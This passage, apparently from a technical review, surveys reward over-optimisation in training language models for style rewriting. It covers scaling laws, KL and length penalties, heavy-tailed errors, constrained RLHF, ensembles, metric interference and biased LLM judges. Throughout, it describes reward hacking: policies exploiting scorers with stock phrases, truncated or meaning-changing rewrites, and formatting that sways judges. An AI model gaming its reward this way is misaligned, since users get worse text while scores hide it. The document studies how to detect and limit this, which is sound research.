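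### Growth to the cap, and one collapse

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, observed both extremes in the same project. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Another language model, the verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria with positive and negative points. They capped answers at 5,000 tokens but applied no separate length penalty and no effective KL penalty.

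Average answer length grew from about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones to about 4,900 on both, whichever verifier supplied the rewards. By the end, the length cap cut off 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the run. The financial run with 96% of its answers cut off had a final score of 0.38, compared with about 0.45 for runs with several other verifiers. Truncation may have contributed to the lower score, but the verifier also differed. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the extra text was useful detail and how much was padding.

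The collapse happened on the medical questions, when Plesner and colleagues trained the smallest model with a weak verifier that agreed with stronger judges only about half the time. Average length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49. On the hard questions, the score fell from 0.08 before training to 0.03. They do not explain the collapse. One possibility is that a one-token answer avoids nearly all the criteria with negative points, so training could favour it when the verifier awards positive points almost at random.

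A penalty on long answers could have slowed the growth on the legal and financial questions, but it would have made the collapse on the medical ones more likely. Preventing both requires a lower limit on length as well as an upper one.

### Dense text and false text

A model can also save tokens by making its sentences harder to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, and one was usually slightly shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". People use both wordings, but they are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

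Without a KL penalty, every length penalty tested made the model choose the shorter wording almost always. The model also began to omit "that" in constructions it had not seen in training. Adding a KL penalty made the shift more gradual but did not stop it. The model still did its task correctly, so a reward for correctness would not have revealed the problem.

Clark and colleagues did not test whether people found these sentences harder to read. In a separate analysis, they found that recent commercial and open-weight models use more rare word combinations than human writers do, which earlier research links to slower reading. They suggest that one cause may be training models to do mathematics and write code in limited space, but they could not test this on the commercial models. In rewriting, a length penalty could gradually replace ordinary formal English with more telegraphic prose.

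Cutting words can also change what a text claims. Suppose the source is "i can prob make thursday if my kid's better by then". A faithful formal version is "I can probably attend on Thursday if my child has recovered by then". "I can attend on Thursday" is also formal and grammatical, and it uses five words instead of 13, but it turns a conditional offer into a promise. A per-token penalty favours the shorter version, and Frias's results suggest that an embedding similarity score often fails to detect a missing condition.

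The range based on the source's length would penalise the five-word version, but the model could avoid the penalty by writing "I shall be able to attend the meeting on Thursday". This has ten words, one fewer than the source, and makes the same false promise.

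## How can optimisation be limited before the text gets worse?

A length penalty guards against one known failure, but it doesn't stop the model from making a false promise in a text of the right length. Developers can't write a penalty for every exploit in advance. They can instead limit how far they optimise the model against the scores, which requires some idea of when quality starts to fall.

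### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which further optimisation makes the text worse. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, because human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy while tracking the proxy and gold scores.

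One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, as ranked by the proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and with 30,000 answers the gold score went back up to 0.55. But averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell smoothly as the number of answers grew.

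Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n selection the divergence follows directly from $n$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

That is 1.2 for the best of 8 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. In the formulas below, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks.

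| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance where the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ in the best-of-n formula, the best of 8 samples has 80% of the largest possible gain, the gain peaks at about $n=147$, and by $n=60{,}000$ it has fallen to 66% of the peak. Most of the gain comes early, so stopping somewhat too soon loses little of it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula itself using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

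Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. More training labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

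$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. With equal variances that is half a point, which is disappointing but still a gain. For quality to fall, the proxy must be wrong in a more systematic way, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame text unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods in the Direct Preference Optimization family, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent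 across training methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy at divergence $K$ from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

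$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A similar argument bounds the gain by what $M$ comparisons can reveal. Together,

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation has no more information to use. The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the comparisons adds about 0.69 to the budget, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling $n$.

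In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples, not policy training. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well. For larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. Under either formula, protection against over-optimisation grows slowly with more data, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

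All of these curves use a model's judgments as ground truth, and none comes from style rewriting. A developer can use their shape as a guide but can't assume that the peak will be in the same place.

### What a KL penalty limits

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. Training with a stronger penalty settled at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the gap between them was larger. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, says in the textbook chapter *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence.

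A penalty can produce better results than training too far. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate. However, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) argues that penalties on divergence and length also limit what the model can learn and often hurt performance.

A KL penalty discourages harmless changes as well as harmful ones. For example, in a model that writes formal messages, the share with a wrong date might rise from 0.1% to 5%, or the share that use "I am unable to" instead of "I cannot" might rise from 5% to 90%. If nothing else about the messages changes, the rise in wrong dates gives a divergence of 0.15, while the harmless change in wording gives a divergence of 2.4. A penalty strong enough to prevent the wrong dates would discourage the new wording far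 more.

Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n sampling, both in reaching peak quality and in passing it. A divergence limit suited to best-of-n would therefore stop reinforcement learning much too soon.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

For some kinds of error, even a very small divergence gives no protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

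$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all } t>0$$

If the rewards for the base model's outputs are heavy-tailed, there is provably a policy with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. If the heavy tail comes from error in the proxy reward, the true quality of this policy's outputs may be no better than the base model's.

To build such a policy, pick a very high reward $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The divergence it costs is roughly

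$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

With $c=1$ and a tail that shrinks as $1/x^3$, the KL divergence is about 0.013 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0017 at $t=10{,}000$. With a light tail that shrinks as $e^{-x}$, it stays near 1 however large $t$ is.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were approximately normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the reward model overrated. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

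A proxy can be over-optimised even if its error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps improving as the penalty weakens if the error is both light-tailed and independent of quality. In practice, the error probably does depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exact except on mediocre texts, those with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality, but a text with a proxy reward of 6 is far more likely to be mediocre with a large error than to have a quality of 6. Average quality stays below 1, the top of the mediocre range, however high the required proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation.

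Two later papers replace or supplement the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can put more weight on large increases in probability. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the reward from growing without bound when the reward has "sub-Weibull" tails, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as $1/x^3$. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which also appears in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. In the example of the formal messages, the chi-squared divergence is 2.4 for the wrong dates and 15.2 for the harmless phrase. The harmless phrase is still penalised more, but about 6 times as much instead of 16.

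A simpler remedy is to cap the reward. The usual scores for rewriting already have a cap, since a classifier's probability and a cosine cannot exceed 1 and a log-likelihood cannot exceed 0. Unlimited reward growth is therefore a problem mainly for developers who use raw classifier logits. Capped scores can still be over-optimised, however. In the earlier example with the swapped days, quality collapsed even though no score was above 1. A lower cap can help. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* found that capping the reward had much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, and that rewards worked best when they grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

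### A separate limit for each reward

A single limit on divergence or training time works poorly for three scores because each may stop being useful at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead set a separate limit for each reward. They call the level at which a reward stops tracking quality its proxy point.

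Researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how much the output's wording overlaps with the real next line, counting synonyms as matches. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts the output and the real line in the same category, such as question or information, and 0 otherwise. Instead of human judgments, they used an evaluation score that averaged three other measures of word overlap and three of diversity and length.

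To find the proxy points, they trained models on one reward at a time, either METEOR or intent, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds for each. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. But optimising one reward also changes the other, so the best level for a reward on its own may be wrong for the pair. They therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, leaving out regions with little data. The surface peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, a different point from the peaks found for each reward separately. Something similar could happen in rewriting if a stock phrase raises both the style and fluency scores. By the time the style score reaches the best level found for style alone, the fluency score may have passed the best level found for fluency alone.

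The next step is to hold each reward at its proxy point $\theta_i$ while staying as close as possible to the original model:

$$\max_\pi\ v_{\text{KL}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(\pi)=\theta_i\ \text{for every reward } i$$

Here $v_i$ is the policy's average reward $i$, and $v_{\text{KL}}$ is the negative of its divergence from the original model. Each reward gets a weight $\mu_i$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training:

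$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i+\eta\,(\theta_i-v_i)$$

Suppose the target for style is 0.80 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The weight on style rises by 0.05 if outputs average 0.70 and falls by 0.03 if they average 0.86. If the weight becomes negative, training lowers the style score. Moskovitz and colleagues passed the weights through a function that kept them between −1 and 1, because they were otherwise unstable.

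They compared this method with several others:

| Method | What training aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact targets | Stay near the original model, each reward at its proxy point | Best evaluation score at the end |
| Minimum targets | Stay near the original model, each reward at or above its proxy point | Slightly lower, as intent drifted past its target |
| Ceilings | Raise the weighted sum, each reward below its proxy point | Worse, with strongly oscillating weights |
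| Squared distance | Reduce the distance to the targets, with fixed weights | Below the two best methods |
| Ordinary PPO | Raise the weighted sum, with a KL limit | Below the two best methods |

The comparison was reasonably fair, since the fixed-weight methods got ten tuning runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. Setting the targets 10% lower reduced the final score, and setting them 10% higher led to over-optimisation. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those from each reward alone. When training ran three times as long, exact targets held up better than ordinary PPO, though one of the three runs became unstable about two thirds of the way through.

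Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run. After reaching each pair of targets, the algorithm used the evaluation score to choose the next pair. This gave strong results with much less computation, but the range of achievable targets was small, so the starting guesses may already have been good. With BLEU as a third reward, the search beat a tuned PPO baseline in a third of the training steps. However, BLEU is also one of the six measures in the evaluation score, so this is a weak test.

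The method needs some measure of true quality, and the one used here was crude. Replying to a speaker who had just been rejected by a university, the model with exact targets wrote "What did you do?" and scored higher than ordinary PPO. Moskovitz and colleagues say they designed the score to study over-optimisation, not to imitate human ratings. The experiments show that adaptive weights can hold rewards near chosen levels and that good levels improve a held-out measure, but not that people would prefer the text.

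A developer of a rewriting model would need human judgments, or at least a better judge. The fitted surface kept its basic shape with only five evaluations per run, so ten runs would need 50 evaluations. At 100 rewrites each, that makes 5,000 ratings, which a company could afford, though the expense is not trivial. The targets also apply to averages. If half the rewrites score 1.0 for style and half score 0.6, the average is 0.80, even if the rewrites scoring 1.0 are made up of stock phrases.

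Later papers have adapted the idea. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used it as a baseline with one learned reward, repeating the search for the proxy point and keeping the most cautious value. *IR$^3$* (2026) penalises estimated reward hacking with an adaptive weight, which increases when the estimate passes a ceiling and decreases when the estimate falls.

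### Do more scorers help?

A developer can add scorers for other qualities, for example by checking names and dates as well as style, or add more scorers for the same quality, such as five style classifiers that differ only in their random seeds. A group of scorers for the same quality is called an ensemble. An ensemble of style classifiers can correct the mistakes of a single classifier, but it can't detect a wrong date.

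Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models against a gold model. They combined the scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

$$r=\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_k)-\lambda\,\text{Var}(r_1,\ldots,r_k)$$

The table applies these rules to three style classifiers, with invented scores and $\lambda=2$.

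| Output | Classifier scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound rewrite | 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A rewrite that one classifier overrates | 0.99, 0.65, 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Stock phrases | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The mean still ranks the overrated rewrite above the sound one, but the two cautious rules do not. Every rule ranks the stock phrases first because all the classifiers make the same mistake.

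For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models. The improvement was about 75% when they mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement among human raters. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean over-optimised when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

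Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preference data. They pretrained five versions of a model from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two with different pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles with different pretraining also worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task with best-of-n, the win rates over the original model were:

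| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model also preferred the ensembles, but its judgments showed more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

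### Errors that all the scorers share

Suppose each scorer's error is the sum of a part common to all the scorers, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and an independent part of its own, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. Averaging $k$ scorers leaves an error with variance

$$\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}$$

If the error that scorers share and the error specific to each scorer both have a variance of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the total variance from 1.0 to 0.6, and adding more scorers can't bring it below 0.5. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement doesn't help with the shared error either.

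Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that reward models share, some of which would matter in rewriting. Reward models for summary quality favoured length and copying, and with an ensemble as the reward, both the summaries and their longest overlap with the source document doubled in length. Reward models for factual consistency all favoured short, vague summaries, so the policy dropped numbers. In a chat task, about half the answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad training examples. Training can push a policy far beyond that region, to texts where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

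Similarity scorers seem especially prone to failing on the same text. Given Frias's results, averaging several embedding models would probably not catch a changed meeting time. Combining different kinds of scorer, such as an embedding model and a program that compares dates, should help more because they are less likely to fail together.

Much of the later work on ensembles tries to reduce the computation they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several small scoring layers on one shared network and takes the lowest score. According to a review of such methods in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles that also adapt the network through small add-on weights (LoRA) resist reward hacking better than separate scoring layers alone. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate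 the uncertainty of a single trained reward model instead of using an ensemble. Sharing a network may lose useful diversity, though, since Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Style classifiers are small enough that a developer could start each one from a different pretrained model.

### Updating the scorer

A developer can retrain an existing scorer on the policy's newest outputs instead of adding new scorers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Two rounds add $0.69\,\beta d$, and doubling to four rounds adds the same amount again. The survey likewise reports that each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

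*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the outputs a policy would choose, while still fitting the human preference data. The early style-transfer systems of Gong and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues similarly kept retraining their classifiers on generated sentences. Retraining removes exploits as they appear, but it also keeps changing the reward, which can make it harder for training to converge.

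### Stopping early

The most direct limit is to stop training when quality starts to fall, which can work better than a permanent KL penalty. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), researchers used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On two datasets, GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than models from both ordinary training and training with a KL penalty. The researchers attribute this to the penalty restricting what the policy can learn.

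Early stopping depends heavily on the signal used to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) monitors scores on separate evaluation tasks and stops a run when they show over-optimisation. In a simulation with both healthy and hacked runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false alarms, while stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only about half as many over-optimising runs. These figures have not yet been checked against real training runs.

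With several rewards, stopping early is a compromise, since the similarity score may have passed its useful level while style is still improving. It also requires frequent checks: Zogaj and colleagues' model, for example, went from readable rewrites to repeated high-fives within 1,000 training steps. A developer who keeps a copy of the model at every check can go back to the best one, so stopping late wastes only computing time.

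## How can over-optimisation be detected when the training scores look good?

A developer who saves a copy of the model at every check can't tell from the training scores which copy writes best. Testing on new source texts doesn't solve this if the same scorers grade the results. It shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but a style classifier that overrates "I regret to inform you" will overrate it in the new rewrites too.

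### Metric interference

Researchers often evaluate models with the same scorers they used in training. Liu and May, for example, reused their reward models this way, though they also collected human ratings. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the problem metric interference, where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system and to evaluate it. They measured its effects in machine translation.

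In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence. A metric compared each candidate with the others, and the system kept the one with the best expected score. In the table, chrF measures character overlap with a human translation, BLEU measures word overlap, and XCOMET, COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics.

| Selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET |
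|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| By COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| By BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

A developer who selected by COMET would have seen an improvement when checking with XCOMET but a clear decline when checking with chrF. Neither check is conclusive, because XCOMET is closely related to COMET and chrF can penalise a good translation for using different words from the human translation.

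The distortion was clearer in individual sentences. In those whose chrF score did not change, selection by COMET still raised the COMET score by almost two points on average. If COMET had not also been used to select the outputs, a gain that large would suggest that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time. In a 2024 translation competition, a system that selected its outputs by COMET came first on automatic metrics in every language pair, but not in the human rankings.

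Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a model trained to evaluate text, to select Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Replacing COMET with XCOMET or MetricX, another neural metric, did not rank the systems in the competition data any more accurately, even though COMET had influenced one of those systems. Pombal and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET had not influenced, so that the predicted score could replace the inflated one. The predicted score was slightly more accurate than COMET for the strongest systems (0.685 compared with 0.678), and its accuracy over all systems was almost identical.

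The distortion was milder in these experiments, which covered selection and the filtering of training data but not reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues' hotel passage, which scored well on BLEURT regardless of the source text, shows that training against a metric can distort its scores far more.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used a more careful protocol. It used one metric only to select translations and five others to evaluate them, and people rated the English-to-Japanese results. But one of the five was a weak check because it belonged to the same family as the selecting metric. For rewriting, a second style classifier trained on the same data as the first would be similarly weak.

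### How well do rewriting metrics agree with people?

A held-out metric also has to be accurate on the kind of text that training produces. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) found that researchers had validated only a few of the field's automatic metrics against human judgments. Even a validated metric can fail on harder examples. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) showed this for metrics of meaning preservation.

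The test set contains 500 rewrites, most of them generated by a language model. Each source has one rewrite that keeps the meaning but changes the style and wording a lot, and another that stays closer to the source but contains an error. In the closer rewrite of "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the president enjoys lunches with "the Brazilian first lady". The table compares each metric's correlation with human ratings on this set and on the outputs of existing systems.

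| Measure of meaning | Existing systems | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Token likelihoods, 8B model | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On ordinary outputs, cosine similarity seemed to match human ratings almost as well as a large language model did, but on the harder set its correlation with those ratings was only 0.01. That value is not typical, because Pauli and colleagues designed the set to separate wording from meaning. However, a model trained on a similarity reward has an incentive to produce such cases, where the wording stays similar but the facts change.

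The likelihood measure in the table is their own proposal. It asks how probable each token of the rewrite is when a language model receives the source with one of three instructions: rewrite it in the target style, paraphrase it or repeat it. The score is

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\max\big(p_i^{\text{style}},\,p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\,p_i^{\text{repeat}}\big)$$

A token that is unlikely under all three instructions probably doesn't come from the source or the change of style. In the message about Tuesday, "four" in place of "three" should be such a token, although averaging over the whole sentence weakens its effect. The measure barely correlated with human ratings on the sentiment examples, so it isn't a general solution.

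A held-out style measure should distinguish degrees of style. For formality, *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* recommends a model that predicts a formality rating over one that only classifies sentences as formal or informal, because its ratings reflect human judgments better.

### Combine the scores before averaging

Krishna and colleagues built a system that scored well on average even though nobody could use its outputs. In a hypothetical example with invented scores, a similar system, A, copies half its inputs and answers the other half with random formal sentences, while system B produces a mediocre but usable rewrite every time.

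| | Style | Similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, copies | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A, random formal sentences | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A, average | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| B, every output | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.27 for A and 0.25 for B, so the useless system comes out ahead. Multiplying the scores of each output first gives 0.05 for A's copies and 0.09 for its random sentences, an average of 0.07, while B still gets 0.25. For style $S$ and similarity $M$, the difference is their covariance:

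$$\mathbb{E}[SM]=\mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[M]+\text{Cov}(S,M)$$

The covariance between System A's two scores is −0.21 because its outputs are good on one score exactly when they are bad on the other, and multiplying the averages does not account for this relationship.

Adding the scores for each output makes no difference, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages. A's mean score is 0.67 and B's is 0.63 either way. The combining rule has to penalise a single low score. Krishna and colleagues count style and fluency as 0 or 1 for each sentence and multiply them by similarity, so a sentence in the wrong style scores 0. *Style Transfer as Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018) applied a similar rule to human ratings, counting a rewrite as successful only if it scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on style, content and fluency.

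A pass mark is also easy to interpret. If every score must reach 0.6, none of A's outputs pass and all of B's do. But a polished rewrite that gives the wrong meeting time would also pass.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can compare the rewrite with the source, so it can detect an error such as a wrong time. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, GPT-4's overall scores correlated with human judgments at 0.73 for English sentiment transfer and 0.65 for detoxification. A geometric mean of the best traditional style, content and fluency metrics correlated at only 0.32 and −0.04 on the same tasks. The choice of judge matters a great deal, since the correlations for Llama 3.1 8B were only 0.08 and 0.18.

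Judges also respond to presentation. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers with a given feature, removed it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two versions. It chose the version with the feature 89.5% of the time for bold text, 88.75% for an affirmative tone, 86.75% for emojis and 80.5% for exclamation marks. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time.

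Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges of answers with the same content, written either in plain prose or with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. The order of the answers, a known source of bias in older judges, hardly affected the verdicts.

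Nor are these biases limited to general questions. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that presentation also sways language models that judge scientific ideas.

A developer can strip formatting from a text before a judge evaluates it, but can't strip politeness or polish from a formal rewrite. A judge biased towards polished text may overrate the same stock phrases as the style classifier. A few training examples can be enough to create such a bias. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs favouring lists to a reward model's training data, its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, although those pairs made up only 0.7% of the data.

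Better instructions help model judges somewhat. Soumik had judges reason step by step and score five criteria, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. The best combination of model and method still agreed with people only 71% of the time.

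### Human ratings

Human ratings are the best available standard for judging a rewrite, but they are noisy. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, raters' agreement on whether a rewrite kept the content had a kappa of 0.173, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hiding the words that carried the style raised kappa to 0.297. Raters apparently had trouble separating changes of style from changes of meaning, which similarity metrics also conflate. Agreement was far higher on Pauli and colleagues' test set, at 0.77 on a related scale, probably because many of its errors were deliberate and clear.

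Published ratings are hard to compare because methods differ. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (2021) found that most researchers ask for direct ratings, usually on a five-point scale, but only 19% of papers reuse an earlier method for evaluating style. A developer choosing between two copies of a model can show raters the source text with both rewrites and ask which rewrite is better. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so a small decline would go unnoticed.

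Human raters can share some of the judges' biases. In conversations that Zhang and colleagues examined, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but a developer should still compare lengths before treating a higher win rate as an improvement.

### Counts, facts and the highest-scoring outputs

Simple counts can detect a collapse with little computation. The share of repeated word pairs would have revealed both the high-fives in Zogaj and colleagues' rewrites and the repetitive answers that Yoon and colleagues got from a likelihood bonus. This measure would miss a model that begins every message with "I regret to inform you", because the phrase appears only once in each message. Finding it requires counting openings and whole sentences across outputs and comparing the counts with human writing in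 the same style, since some repetition is normal in formal letters.

Neither count detects a wrong date, so a program that compares names, numbers and dates is useful, though it misses many other changes of meaning. QuestEval, one of the metrics Pauli and colleagues tested, generates questions and compares the answers found in the source with those found in the rewrite. Its correlation with human ratings was only 0.21 on the harder test set, so it can't replace a strong judge or a human reader.

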